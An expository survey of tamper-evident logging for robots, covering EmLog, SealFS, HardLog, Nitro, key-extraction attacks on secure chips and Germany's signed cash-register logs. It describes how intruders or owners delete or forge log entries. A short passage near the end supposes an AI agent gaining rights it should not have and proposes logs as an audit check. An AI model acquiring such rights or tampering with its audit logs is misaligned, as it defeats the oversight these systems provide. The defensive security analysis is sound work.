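A TPM can't run the logging program, so the program stays in the ordinary operating system, where an intruder with administrator rights can change it. EmLog, a system by Shepherd and colleagues, moves the program into a trusted execution environment (TEE). It uses TrustZone, which divides an ARM processor into a normal world and a secure world. A small collector in Linux, which runs in the normal world, passes each entry to the logger in the secure world.

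EmLog derives intermediate keys from a root key unique to the device, then derives the keys for a group of blocks from each intermediate key. Within a block, every entry has its own key. Someone who steals a block key can forge later blocks in the same group, but not blocks in other groups. Each entry gets a MAC, and each block gets one digital signature over all its MACs, so an auditor can check the log without the secret that Schneier and Kelsey's method requires.

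Shepherd and colleagues tested EmLog on a development board with a 1.2 GHz processor and three sets of log entries:

- more than a million entries from the web servers of the US Securities and Exchange Commission;
- about 166,000 intrusion alerts from a student cyber-defence competition;
- more than 25,000 messages from the board's own start-up and tests.

A MAC took 0.056 milliseconds and a signature took 20, so signing once per block saves a lot of time. Deriving a key took about 1.5 milliseconds, and sealing a block of 100 entries took 116. Shepherd and colleagues report a throughput of 430 to 625 entries a second. The upper figure seems to come from checking logs, because their fastest result for writing and storing entries works out to about 550 a second. All of these rates are far above the ten safety records a second that a robot needs to log.

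The protected log took up almost five times as much space as the plain text, partly because every entry had a fixed text field of 256 bytes. In large blocks, each entry took roughly 600 bytes. A robot writing ten entries a second would fill about 520 MB a day, a tiny fraction of the 4.32 TB of sensor data.

Sealing less often makes EmLog faster but leaves more entries in working memory, where a power failure destroys them. In the largest test, EmLog held 5,000 entries before storing them. At ten entries a second, the robot could lose more than eight minutes of its log, compared with ten seconds if EmLog stored one block of 100 at a time. EmLog keeps the sealed blocks on ordinary flash storage, where an intruder can delete them but can't read or alter them.

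### A stock of keys for robots

SealFS needs neither a network nor special hardware. Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz, who designed it, suggest it for robots in isolated places. It uses a long file of random data called a key stream. Before the robot starts work, an administrator creates the key stream, leaves one copy on the robot's disk and puts another on a USB stick in a safe.

Programs on the robot write to their log files as usual, and SealFS, which runs inside the Linux kernel, intercepts each write. It reads the next piece of the key stream and overwrites that piece on the disk with random data. It then uses the piece as the key for a MAC over the newly logged data and its position in the log, stores the MAC in a separate file, and erases the piece from memory. At an audit, someone connects the robot's disk and the USB stick to a trusted computer, which recomputes all the MACs.

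An intruder finds only the unused part of the key stream, so he can forge future entries but not past ones, as in Schneier and Kelsey's protocol. Past entries are safe only if the disk actually erases the used parts of the stream. Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz call this dependence arguably the weakest point of the system, because secure deletion is hard to guarantee on modern drives.

In 2021 a 32 GB stick cost less than $5. If each entry used up a 32-byte key, the stick would hold a billion keys, enough for three years at ten entries a second. A later version, *SealFSv2* (Guardiola-Múzquiz and Soriano-Salvador, 2022), makes the stored key stream last longer by deriving several keys from each piece of it. The theoretical security falls as the number of keys per piece rises. With 5,120 keys per piece, a billion keys would need a stream of about 6 MB. On ordinary computers, using stored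 keys or a mixture of stored and derived keys was faster than deriving every key from the one before.

An operator who installs SealFS himself can copy the whole key stream and use it to forge the log. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (Abela, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) proposes generating the stream in a hardware security module (HSM) and keeping it there. The module would compute each MAC and then destroy the part of the stream it had used. A separate computer or safe storage would hold a copy of the stream for the audit. An intruder could still use the module to authenticate false new entries, but he could not copy the unused parts of the stream or recover the used ones. A log that passed the check would also be evidence that the robot had used the module.

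Abela and colleagues give the algorithm but no working version or measurements. The module's small memory is one obstacle, which is another reason they suggest deriving several keys from each piece. They also leave open how the module would handle encrypting log entries on top of its other work. Someone still has to keep the copy for the audit, and it should not be the operator.

González-Cantón, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Impact of Strengthening the Accountability and Explainability System in Autonomous Robots*, tested SealFS without such a module on two commercial robots, the outdoor Summit XL and the indoor TIAGo. They ran each test five times, for up to three minutes, and compared SealFS with Linux's usual file system. The average times for one write were:

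| Data | Robot | Usual file system | SealFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated audio messages | Summit XL | 0.018 ms | 0.072 ms |
| Simulated audio messages | TIAGo | 0.015 ms | 0.072 ms |
| Camera frames | Summit XL | 1.5 ms | 15.5 ms |
| Camera frames | TIAGo | 1.3 ms | 11.4 ms |

With SealFS, each short message from the navigation software took about 0.09 milliseconds to write. At that speed, writing ten safety records a second would take less than a millisecond of each second. González-Cantón and colleagues conclude that SealFS adds only microseconds of delay and causes no significant problem. That is true of the short messages, but SealFS added 10 to 14 milliseconds to each camera frame. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces one every 33 milliseconds, so on the Summit XL the writing alone would use almost half of that time. The amount of video written per second fell by only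 3 to 4%, though.

SealFS used 0.6% of the processor's time. The paper lists SealFS's power use as 3.1 milliwatts in one place and an average of 0.36 milliwatts in another, both estimated on a separate computer instead of the robots. The difference hardly matters for a Summit XL, which draws at least 85 watts. The paper presents the work as a test for ROS 2, the newer version of a widely used set of robot software, but lists both robots as running Noetic, a release of the older version. SealFS works at the level of files, so its write times probably depend little on which version the robots ran.

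### How many records can an intruder remove?

A chip may be too slow to sign every record, so the robot might write ten records a second but have its chip sign only the latest hash, with a counter value, once a second. Each signature protects every record up to that hash, and later records stay unprotected until the next signature.

An intruder who takes over just before a signature is due finds ten unsigned records. He can delete or rewrite them, recompute the hashes and let the chip sign the result. If he arrives at a random moment, he finds about five on average. Signing takes time as well, so the number of records at risk is at most about

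N = r × (T + s)

where r is the number of records per second, T the interval between signatures and s the time that one signature takes. With EmLog's 20 milliseconds, N is 10 × 1.02, or 10.2, so an eleventh record is occasionally at risk. A chip that took 300 milliseconds would raise N to 13.

Losing ten records means losing one second of the log, during which a robot moving at 1.6 m/s travels 1.6 metres. The last second before a collision is the one an auditor most wants to see. The robot could request an extra signature whenever somebody pressed the stop button or the measured distance fell below half a metre. Signing every record would cut the loss to one or two records, but at 20 milliseconds per signature it would keep the signer busy a fifth of the time. A chip that takes 300 milliseconds per signature could sign only three of the ten records written each second.

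Frequent signing also wears out the chip's memory. The chip has to save its counter in permanent memory so that a power cut doesn't reset it, but each memory cell can be written only a limited number of times. The table assumes that a cell lasts for 100,000 writes, a common rating for this type of memory, and that the counter always uses the same cell. It doesn't include signing time.

| Time between signatures | Records at risk | Signatures a year | Life of the memory cell |
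|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1 | 315 million | 3 hours |
| 1 second | 10 | 31.5 million | 28 hours |
| 1 minute | 600 | 526,000 | 69 days |
| 15 minutes | 9,000 | 35,000 | 2.9 years |

Ghaf, a software platform, seals its logs with changing keys every fifteen minutes by default, according to Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing*. That interval may suit a computer whose administrator checks the log every hour, but it could leave the record of a whole accident unprotected.

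A chip can sign once a second for ten years if it spreads the writes over about 3,200 cells. Alternatively, it could count in working memory and save only every thousandth value, which would make a single cell last about three years. After a power cut, the chip would skip ahead to the next thousand to avoid reusing a number. The skipped numbers would look like deleted entries, so the chip would have to sign a record of the jump.

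The robot can protect the unsigned records by giving each one a MAC with a fresh key, as Schneier and Kelsey do. An intruder can then delete the last ten records but can't replace them with false ones. Computing a MAC takes only a fraction of a millisecond. Some records may be exposed before they reach the log. *Faster Yet Safer*, a paper on logging in Linux, describes how system messages wait in a queue before a secure logger receives them. The wait grows when the machine is busy, so an attacker can gain time by causing a burst of events. Other designers put the log on a separate storage device to shorten this wait.

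All these figures are for an intruder who arrives at a particular moment. The owner controls the robot from the beginning and can alter any record before the chip receives it. The interval limits only how long he has to notice that a record is damaging and change it, and only if the chip adds the time from its own clock to each signature. Otherwise he could delay the request.

### When the owner attacks the chip

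The owner also has the chip for as long as he likes and can send it to a laboratory. Shepherd and colleagues did not design EmLog to resist physical attacks, and they advise caution about using it for military or government work because, without a TPM, it lacks strong physical protection. Abela and colleagues add that researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on all the main processor TEEs. They blame the fact that protected and ordinary programs share the same circuits, which is one reason they favour a separate module.

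Separate chips have failed too. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack that recovers private signing keys from Infineon secure elements. In 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, which extracts keys from the TEEs of Intel and AMD server processors. Both attacks require physical access to the hardware, which a robot's owner has.

An owner who obtained the key from a secure element could sign a new r₃ under number 3, along with a complete false history before and after it. The monotonic counter would not prevent this, because he could sign any number without using the chip. If he stole the attestation key, which a TEE uses to sign statements about its software, he could run an altered logging program and present a validly signed statement that the approved one was running. In both cases, the hash chain and signatures would pass verification.

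Yubico, whose security keys contained the affected Infineon chips, replaced the faulty software in newer keys but could not update those it had already sold. A robot may work for ten years, so its maker should plan for replacing the chip. Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail by saying that their TEEs are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That exclusion is a problem for an auditor whose main suspect keeps the machine in his own warehouse, though it may be reasonable for a server in a guarded data centre.

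Replacing the signing key regularly reduces the damage if someone steals a key late in the chip's life. Suppose the chip replaces its key every month, erases the old one and has the regulator record each new public key. An owner who extracts December's key can't use it to forge November's log. But if he breaks into the chip in its first week, he may be able to follow every later key change. Each robot should also have its own keys, so that opening one chip doesn't endanger the whole fleet's logs.

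Sending the log's latest hash to the regulator every day limits the damage further, because a stolen key cannot change a hash that the regulator already holds. Each message contains the hash, a counter value and a signature. It is about 100 bytes, so ten years of daily messages take up less than 400 KB.

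## HardLog and Nitro: protecting a full event log at speed

The warehouse robot writes ten safety records a second, and a chip can cover all ten with one signature. A busy server can produce several hundred thousand log entries a second if its operating system records what every program does. These entries describe system calls, which are requests that programs make to the operating system, such as to open a file, send data or start another program. A typical entry takes 200 to 1,024 bytes and gives the time, the program, the user and the details of the request. The log is full in the sense that it covers so many events, though its entries usually leave out the contents of the file or message.

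HardLog (2022) and Nitro (2025) are research systems that protect such logs from an intruder who takes over the operating system. HardLog sends the entries to a separate storage device, while Nitro authenticates them in software and leaves them on the machine's own disk.

### The unprotected interval

New log entries wait in the operating system's memory before they reach safe storage, and an intruder who takes over in that time can erase the ones that show how the break-in happened. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) reports that existing systems may wait tens of seconds, while an attacker needs only a few hundred milliseconds to tamper with the log. Some attacks are much faster. In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar tried the available exploits for three recent Linux vulnerabilities, and all of them gained full control within 15 milliseconds.

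The obvious remedy is to write each entry to safe storage before allowing the event it describes, but this is slow because every write takes a fixed set-up time, however little data it carries. Over a USB 3.0 connection, Ahmad and colleagues measured 90 microseconds to write one 512-byte block and 4.4 milliseconds to write 1 MB, or about 2,000 blocks. Each block in the large write therefore took about 2.2 microseconds, while a block written alone took 41 times as long. On the fastest connection they tested, large writes raised throughput 78-fold.

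In their tests, memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory for websites, produced 487,000 log entries a second. Writing one second's entries over USB, one at a time, would take 44 seconds. Writing the robot's ten safety records this way would take less than a millisecond, so the robot could write each one immediately.

### HardLog: a separate device for the log

HardLog makes programs wait only for the events most likely to give an intruder control. Ahmad and colleagues classify 11 system calls as critical, including those that start programs or change permissions. Another 33 are non-critical, such as reading a file or opening a network connection. HardLog handles each event as follows:

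1. The kernel, the core of the operating system, writes an entry into a buffer in the computer's memory.
2. If the event is critical, the program pauses while HardLog sends everything in the buffer to the device. It continues once the device confirms receipt.
3. If the event is non-critical, the program continues at once, and HardLog sends the entry shortly afterwards.

An intruder who gains control by starting a malicious program will find that the entries leading up to that moment are already out of reach. For non-critical events, the longest delay before an entry is safe is

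d = 2t + c

where t is the time needed to send a full buffer and receive confirmation, and c is the time needed to interrupt other work. The factor of 2 covers an entry that arrives just after a full buffer has begun to leave, which must wait for that transfer and then for its own. With a 1 MB buffer, t was about 6 milliseconds. Ahmad and colleagues ran 12 threads that generated entries as fast as possible, and the delay stayed under 15 milliseconds. A 10 MB buffer raised the maximum to 83 milliseconds.

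An attacker without administrator rights might try to lengthen the delay by keeping the machine busy. HardLog therefore runs its sending program at the highest priority, shields it from most interrupts and reserves part of the processor's cache for it. If the buffer fills up anyway, HardLog pauses the programs generating entries instead of dropping any.

The device adds each entry after the last one and accepts no command from the host to change or delete anything. An administrator can read the log or free up space over an encrypted connection in which both prove their identity. The host relays these messages, so an intruder can block them, though he can't forge them. If he blocks them, the administrator has to recover the machine to get the log. If somebody cuts the power, the device needs about a second of backup power to save the entries in its own memory.

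The HardLog prototype consisted of a $60 development board and a $60 solid-state drive. It slowed eight programs, including a web browser, a web server and several databases, by a geometric mean of 6.3%. Auditd, Linux's standard audit system, slowed them by 9.5% without protecting its log. The slowdown varied widely between programs. The database Redis ran 48% slower with HardLog and 64% slower with auditd. GNU Octave, which does scientific calculations, ran slower with HardLog than with auditd because it triggered 73 critical events a second.

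Ahmad and colleagues assume that the machine is honest until an intruder takes it over and that nobody physically attacks the device. They treat all entries written after the takeover as worthless. These assumptions suit a company defending its laptops against outside hackers, but not an audit of a robot's own operator, who controls the machine from the start. The auditor would have to ignore the whole log.

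The operator would normally also be the administrator and hold the key that authorises deletion. A regulator could hold that key instead. But when the device is nearly full, HardLog pauses every program that attempts a logged event, so the robot's software could freeze if the regulator were slow to free space.

All three of HardLog's designers later helped write a critique of it. In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) argue that 15 milliseconds is still too long, because a simple attack on their machine overwrote a chosen part of memory in about 5. They also checked how many of the system calls in 164 published exploits would be logged. The best of seven common sets of logging rules, taken from academic systems such as HardLog, covered an average of 15.4%, so an auditor could have an untouched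 log that omits most of the attack.

Their replacement, OmniLog, records every system call. It puts the entries in memory that the operating system can't reach and copies them to protected storage later. Prototypes on Arm and x86 processors slowed programs by an average of 3.2% and 3.6%.

### Nitro: authentication without special hardware

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, which protects the log with software alone. Nitro runs in the Linux kernel through eBPF, which loads small, automatically checked programs without changing the kernel. It computes a MAC for each entry as the event happens, then replaces the key and erases the old one, as Schneier and Kelsey's protocol does.

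Nitro combines the MACs into a single running tag. For the robot's three records, the tag would be

T₃ = MAC(K₁, r₁) ⊕ MAC(K₂, r₂) ⊕ MAC(K₃, r₃)

where ⊕ is exclusive or, an operation that combines two numbers bit by bit. The auditor checks the tag with her copy of the initial secret.

If the tag is wrong, the auditor also wants to know which records she can still trust. Saving intermediate tags on the disk would help her, but an intruder who can read them could use them to hide a deletion. KennyLoggings, an earlier system, saves them in readable form, so an intruder could delete r₃ and replace T₃ with the saved T₂, which is the correct tag for the two remaining records.

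Nitro prevents this truncation by encrypting the tags it saves. It stores T₂ ⊕ X₂, where X₂ is a mask derived from a secret that Nitro then overwrites. The intruder can't remove the mask or work back from T₃ to T₂ without the erased key K₃. The auditor can recompute every mask and look for the last saved tag that matches. Entries before that point are genuine if they were logged before the break-in. Nitro saves tags only occasionally, to limit overhead.

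Nitro gives each processor core its own key, secret and tag, so that all the cores can sign at once instead of taking turns with a single sequence of keys. On a test machine with 36 logical cores, the keys and secrets took about 1.2 KB of memory. KennyLoggings keeps 3.2 MB of precomputed keys, a larger target for attacks that leak data from memory. An auditor of Nitro's log has to merge one sequence per core by time stamp, so the cores' clocks must agree.

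Nitro also shortens log entries. In a test that simulated a mail server, its entries averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for auditd's. Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better with everyday programs.

Under heavy load, a logger may drop entries because its buffers are full. Zhao and colleagues compared Nitro with QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, and eAudit, a fast logger with no cryptographic protection. They also added Nitro's cryptography to eAudit. Four of their seven stress tests gave these losses:

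| Test | QuickLog2 | eAudit with Nitro's cryptography | eAudit | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating a mail server | 93.9% | 35.7% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Listing files | 98.0% | 48.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| Reading and writing data | 98.0% | 52.1% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 30.9% | 9.8% | 0% | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues summarize other systems' losses as 31–98%, but that range describes only QuickLog2. Adding the cryptography to eAudit without redesigning the rest of the logger lost up to half the entries, so the cryptography alone isn't enough. In the mail-server test, better timing of the transfers between Nitro's buffers explained 53 to 73% of the variation in lost entries, and separate keys for each core explained most of the rest.

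Even a loss of 2% could be a problem for an auditor. Mishra and Sekar point out that in earlier tamper-evident systems, losing one entry makes it impossible to verify any later ones. Nitro's keys also change with every entry, so losing an entry after signing it would probably have the same effect. Mishra and Sekar avoid this in their system WinSeal by deriving each key from the entry's sequence number, so the auditor can see the gap and continue checking after it.

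### What Nitro-R leaves out

A variant called Nitro-R removes repeated entries before signing or storing them. It drops an entry if it has kept one with the same process, system call and arguments within the past second. Nitro-R cut redundant entries by 88% in the stress tests and 50% with everyday programs. The paper's introduction says that Nitro-R reduced overhead by an average of 34% compared with Nitro, but its results section gives 24% for the stress tests and 11% for everyday programs.

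Zhao and colleagues report zero data loss for Nitro-R, but they count only "effective" log data. The auditor still loses the number of repeats and their times. Suppose the robot's software sends the same stop command ten times in a second because the motor controller isn't responding. Nitro-R might keep only the first, and the auditor would see nothing unusual. If the arguments in the log gave only a message's destination and length, different messages that matched on both could also look like repeats.

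The final tag would be valid in both cases, because Nitro-R drops the repeats before signing. Adding a count to the entry it keeps would show how many repeats there were, but not when they occurred. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that timing becomes less precise, but cite earlier research that found little effect on investigations. They recommend the original Nitro for banks, governments and critical infrastructure.

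### Deleted logs, false alarms and awkward hardware

Ahmad and colleagues object to tamper-evident systems because detecting a deletion doesn't bring the entries back. Zhao and colleagues concede that software such as Nitro can't stop an intruder from wiping the disk. Mishra and Sekar explain that without the entries, investigators don't know which files the intruder touched and must assume that the whole machine is compromised. They see deterrence as the main benefit of detection, because an intruder may choose to leave traces that might go unnoticed rather than delete them and be certain to set off an alarm.

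A failed check is less certain evidence of tampering after a crash. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a crash can destroy tags and entries still in memory, so the log fails its check even though nobody has touched it. Crash attacks exploit this, and *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance* (Blass and Noubir, 2017) showed that a log looks the same after such an attack as after a power failure. Nitro passes entries out of the kernel about once a second in its tested configuration, so a crash could destroy roughly the last second of the log.

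HardLog doesn't check for tampering, so it raises no false alarms. It also can't detect an intruder who is fast enough to alter the last 15 milliseconds of entries before they leave the host.

Zhao and colleagues object that special hardware slows the machine down and is impractical in the cloud or on ordinary computers. Their point about the cloud is strong, because a customer who rents a virtual machine can't plug a device into the server. Their evidence on speed is less applicable to HardLog, which they did not test because of its hardware requirements. They compared Nitro with NoDrop, which relies on a memory-protection feature of Intel processors, and found that Nitro's overhead was on average more than ten times lower. But Nitro, unlike NoDrop, does not guarantee that it loses no entries. They also describe hardware-based systems as making every event wait for storage, but HardLog does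 this for only 11 of its 44 system calls.

Zhao and colleagues suggest pairing tamper-evident software with storage like HardLog's, so that the entries survive and the auditor can tell which are genuine. WinSeal achieves something similar on standard hardware by sending authenticated entries to a remote server, usually within 5 milliseconds and always within 10. In demanding tests, it added 15% to programs' running time, or 9.5% without the authentication. When the network fails, entries accumulate on the machine, where an intruder can delete them but can't hide the deletion.

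### From servers to robots and AI agents

Ahmad and colleagues tested HardLog on a six-core desktop computer. Zhao and colleagues ran most of their Nitro tests on virtual machines with 36 logical cores and 300 GB of memory. Neither group tested a robot or an AI agent.

The results apply most directly to an AI agent that runs commands on a Linux computer, since its commands produce ordinary system calls. The assumptions also fit an auditor who trusts the computer's owner but worries that the agent might gain rights it shouldn't have. Nitro would be the easier choice on a rented virtual machine. With either system, the auditor would still need a separate record of the agent's prompts and messages.

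Agents and robots could both use HardLog's division of events. An agent could wait for confirmation from the log before deleting a file or making a payment. With a 1 MB buffer, the wait would average about 6 milliseconds at worst, which is negligible for an agent that takes seconds to choose its next action. A robot could wait before it starts moving again after a stop. It should never wait before an emergency stop, even though auditors most want a record of that event.

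The average slowdowns are a poor guide to performance on robots. If a robot's controller has to respond every 10 milliseconds, a single 6-millisecond pause could matter more than a 6% loss of speed over an hour. HardLog's sending program might also compete with the motor control software for the highest priority. Nitro used about 345 MB of ordinary memory and reserved another 65 MB in the kernel, which is a lot for a small robot. It also can't run on a simple safety controller that lacks an operating system with eBPF support. False alarms after power failures may be more common on robots, because batteries run out.

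HardLog's USB speed measurements apply to a robot with the same connection. The prototype received about 240 MB a second, enough for the robot's 50 MB a second of sensor data, but that data would fill the prototype's 250 GB drive in 83 minutes. The same drive could hold four years of safety records written at ten a second and 200 bytes each.

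## Germany's signed cash-register logs

HardLog and Nitro are research systems, but shops and restaurants across Germany already keep signed logs. German law requires a certified security module to number, timestamp and sign every record a cash register makes. The registers therefore provide evidence of how well logs like a robot's work when they are widely used and their operators may want to cheat.

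As early as 2003, Germany's federal audit court examined ways of manipulating cash registers and warned of lost tax (Bundesrechnungshof, 2016). Apparently, some manufacturers usually built in a means of manipulation because their registers would not sell without one, according to tax officials' findings from 2015 cited in *Zu den neuen Vorgaben des BSI bei der Kassendatenfiskalisierung*, an article on the technical rules. Parliament passed the law in December 2016. The security device has been compulsory since 1 April 2021, after several postponements during the pandemic, according to NWB Verlag's *Handbuch zur Kassenführung* (2023).

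### An evening in a restaurant

In guideline TR-03153, BSI (2018), Germany's federal office for information security, describes a device made up of a security module, a storage medium and a standard interface. BSI has since revised the guideline and lists version 1.1.1 as current. Under the 2018 version, the device handles a restaurant bill like this:

1. When the waiter enters the first order, the register sends the device its own serial number, the type of transaction and the order. The module fixes the time, raises its transaction number by one, raises a separate signature counter by one, and signs all of this together.
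2. When the guest orders more, the register sends the addition within a set number of seconds. The module can sign it at once or hold it until the next signature.
3. When the guest pays, the module fixes the time again, raises the signature counter and signs whatever it has not yet signed. The transaction number stays the same. The register must close a cancelled order in the same way.
4. The register prints a receipt with the transaction number and the start and end times.

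The device stores every signed message and must block deletion until somebody has exported the data. The owner may then clear the device and keep the exported file. An inspector can ask for one sale, a range of transaction numbers or a period of time, and the export includes the certificates needed to check the signatures.

Suppose two tables are eating at once and the module signs every update:

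| Time | Event | Transaction number | Signature counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:02 | Table 4 orders soup | 501 | 1203 |
| 19:05 | Table 7 orders coffee | 502 | 1204 |
| 19:20 | Table 4 adds wine | 501 | 1205 |
| 19:25 | Table 7 pays | 502 | 1206 |
| 20:10 | Table 4 pays | 501 | 1207 |

If the owner removes table 4's whole bill from the exported file, transaction 501 is missing, along with signatures 1203, 1205 and 1207. If he removes only the wine order, the transaction numbers are complete but signature 1205 is missing. If the module had held the wine order back until the guest paid, the order would be part of the final message, and removing it would invalidate that message's signature.

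The fields that the module must sign don't include a hash of the previous message, so only the numbers link the messages. An inspector therefore needs every message, as with the counter-only chip that Levin and colleagues designed. But if one is lost, she can still check the later ones.

If the owner deletes the newest messages, the inspector can detect this by buying a coffee, because her receipt shows the module's current count. The owner also can't backdate a sale unnoticed, because the device records each change to its clock as a separate event.

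### Repeated numbers and new keys

According to BSI's FAQ, a module must never give two transactions the same number, even when two registers share the module. But the numbering restarts at 0 after a key change, so two different sales can both have the number 501, and an inspector has to read each number together with the key that signed it. Two sales with the same number and the same key would point to a faulty or copied module, or a stolen key.

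The device's serial number is a hash of its public key, so a new key also means a new serial number. The business has to report this number to the tax office. Otherwise an owner could run two devices, each with a complete log, and show the inspector only one. According to the federal government's answer to questions in parliament, *Erfassung elektronischer Aufzeichnungssysteme mit Technischer Sicherheitseinrichtung nach § 146a der Abgabenordnung* (2026), nationwide electronic reporting began only on 1 January 2025. That was almost four years after the device became compulsory. A finance ministry working draft, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Kassenpflicht, zur Bekämpfung von Steuerhinterziehung* (2026), would add an explicit duty to report a change of device within a month.

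The transaction counter needs at least 32 bits, enough for 4.3 billion transactions. A restaurant will never reach that number, but a robot that opened ten transactions a second would reach it in under 14 years. When the counter reaches its maximum, the module must report an error instead of restarting from zero.

### A chip in the shop or a key in a data centre

The security module consists of an application that numbers the transactions and a cryptographic part that holds the key, supplies the time and signs. In a chip-based device, both parts are on the premises. Under BSI's *Certification of technical security devices*, a cloud provider may run the cryptographic part in a secure data centre. If the provider shows that the data centre's physical and organisational security is good enough, the cryptographic part can qualify under a separate, "light" set of requirements.

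The cloud version keeps the key away from the person with the strongest motive to steal it. But it can't sign without a connection, so it is a poor fit for a robot that works out of network range.

The numbering application doesn't necessarily move with the signing key. If it runs on a virtual machine, somebody could try to copy the machine together with its counter. *Zu den neuen Vorgaben des BSI bei der Kassendatenfiskalisierung* discusses a design in which special communication between the application and the remote signing part would prevent this. BSI also requires a separate signing key for each copy of the application, which limits the damage if someone compromises one.

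### The meal nobody entered

Like the robot's chip, the module cannot check whether a record is true, so a €50 meal entered as €5 gets a valid signature. BSI's certificate covers the security device but not the register or its software, so the software could also drop sales before they reach the module.

If a waiter never enters a meal in the register, it gets no number, so the log has no gap to reveal the omission. *Zu den neuen Vorgaben* describes this as probably the simplest and most common form of manipulation, and one that technology can't prevent. The article also quotes BSI's security requirements for the numbering application, which expressly exclude the threat that a business doesn't use its register. DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, reports calls for officials to pay more attention to unentered sales, in addition to later changes to the data. Its members pay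 for the devices, so they have an interest in that argument, but signatures indeed can't reveal unentered sales.

A business can also avoid the device legally. *Merkblatt Kassenführung*, a leaflet from Lower Saxony's tax office, explains that traders without a register may record their sales by hand. In some cases they need only count the cash at the end of the day and calculate the day's takings from that.

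The finance ministry wants to require businesses with annual turnover above €100,000 to use cash registers. PwC's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Kassenpflicht* gives 1 January 2028 as the planned date. The ministry's working draft of June 2026 also proposes up to five years in prison for anyone who uses or sells software that alters recorded data or fails to pass data to the device immediately. A court could then punish someone for withholding data from the device, but prosecutors would still have to find the software.

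### Customers, banks and inspectors as witnesses

The rules that BSI quoted in 2018 require a receipt that anyone can read without a machine. It lists the business, the goods, the price, the tax, the transaction number, and the serial number of the register or the security module. The customer takes the receipt, so the business owner can't change it afterwards.

If an inspector finds a receipt numbered 812, the log for the key that signed it must contain every entry up to 812. A serial number that the tax office doesn't recognize may lead inspectors to a second device. A customer who paid for a meal but received no receipt can testify to a sale that the log may not contain.

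Most customers have no reason to keep the receipt for a small purchase, let alone send it to the tax office. The ministry's working draft would first remove the duty to issue receipts for amounts up to €30 and later replace paper receipts with electronic ones. The exemption would cover many of the small cash purchases an inspector might want to trace. Card payments are also recorded in a bank account, so DIHK considers it unlikely that anyone falsifies card sales in the register.

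Since 2018, inspectors have been able to visit businesses unannounced during business hours. They can compare receipts with the exported log and check that the business uses its device properly. The Bundesrechnungshof's *Milliardenbetrug eindämmen*, published in May 2025, found that inspectors made far too few visits. The target was to visit 2.4% of all businesses each year, or about 190,000 visits. Between 2018 and 2023, the German states never made more than about 15,000 visits in a year, or 8% of the target.

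Some states also carried out "light" inspections, in which officials established the basic facts on site but checked neither receipts nor data, so they couldn't have found a missing number. The states rarely or never inspected vending machines, taximeters or scales with a register function. In *Prüfung durch die Finanzämter nach § 146b AO (Kassen-Nachschau)* (2023), Saxony's audit court, the Sächsischer Rechnungshof, concluded that inspections work in principle but are too rare to have an effect across the state.

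Visits have since increased from 6,536 in 2020 to 19,080 in 2024, according to the Bundesregierung. If the 2024 visits were spread evenly over the 7.8 million businesses that the Bundesrechnungshof counted, each business would be visited about once every 400 years. The interval for a restaurant is probably much shorter, because many of those businesses take little cash and officials choose whom to visit partly by risk. Even the official target would mean one visit per business every 42 years, longer than the eight to ten years that German businesses last on average.

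### Expired certificates and failed devices

BSI's certificates last eight years and require a new assessment after five. BSI (2024) certified one device until November 2032 under a guideline from December 2018, which will be almost 14 years old when the certificate expires. If a robot works for ten years, such a certificate would expire before the robot retires, even if its chip was newly certified on its first day.

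Devices can also lose their security certification early. Without some way to extend it, one vulnerability could leave thousands of shops without a lawful register overnight. In July 2021, BSI published a procedure for temporarily keeping the legally required certification in exceptional cases (BSI, 2021). It covers devices already in use that have a newly discovered vulnerability. It also covers devices that entered service under the transitional rules from when the law was new, which let manufacturers sell some devices for fifteen months on the basis of a favourable expert opinion, before completing the full security certification. The manufacturer can use the time to restore normal certification or to withdraw the devices in an orderly way.

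If the device fails to complete a step, the register must repeat it, and sometimes every step since the last signed message. The storage must keep its data through a power or network failure, and the manufacturer must explain how owners should make backups. If the storage breaks before an export, though, the missing numbers prove only that the sales took place. An owner who retires a device must ensure that nobody can sign with its key again, so the device needs a way to delete or permanently disable the key.

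Faulty records can be expensive for a business even without proof of fraud. *Praxishilfe Kassenführung* (2026), a guide from the skilled-trades association ZDH, warns that a business can owe serious back taxes if inspectors reject its cash records. Owners therefore have a reason to keep backups and explain every gap.

### No figure for the effect on fraud

The Federal Central Tax Office evaluated the law in 2025 and received comments from business groups, including HDE's *Stellungnahme zur Evaluierung des Gesetzes zum Schutz vor Manipulationen an digitalen Grundaufzeichnungen* (2025). The evaluation report, dated 22 December 2025, also examines what it costs businesses to replace or upgrade their registers. Two weeks later, the Bundesregierung told parliament that nobody could estimate how much extra tax the law had brought in, because evasion happens in secret. It also had no national figures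 for how many devices had been reported or how many test purchases had been made.

The older estimates of fraud are too rough for a comparison. The Bundesrechnungshof puts the share of fraud in cash-heavy trades at up to 80%. It cites years-old state government estimates of up to €10 billion a year in evaded tax, and other sources' estimates of up to €70 billion in damage, including social security contributions. The devices may have reduced later changes to records while leading some owners not to enter sales at all. No published data show whether this happened.

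### What carries over to a robot

The most useful idea for a robot is to sign the start of a task before anyone knows how it will end. The warehouse robot could open a transaction when it enters an aisle and close it when it leaves. If its software then withheld the record of a near miss, an auditor would still know that the robot had been in the aisle and for how long. If she found a start without a finish, she would know that something had gone wrong or that the log was incomplete.

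A regulator should also register each robot's chip and public key before the robot starts work, and require a report of every replacement. The certificate should cover the chip and, unlike BSI's, the program that produces the records. The regulator needs enough inspectors to read the logs.

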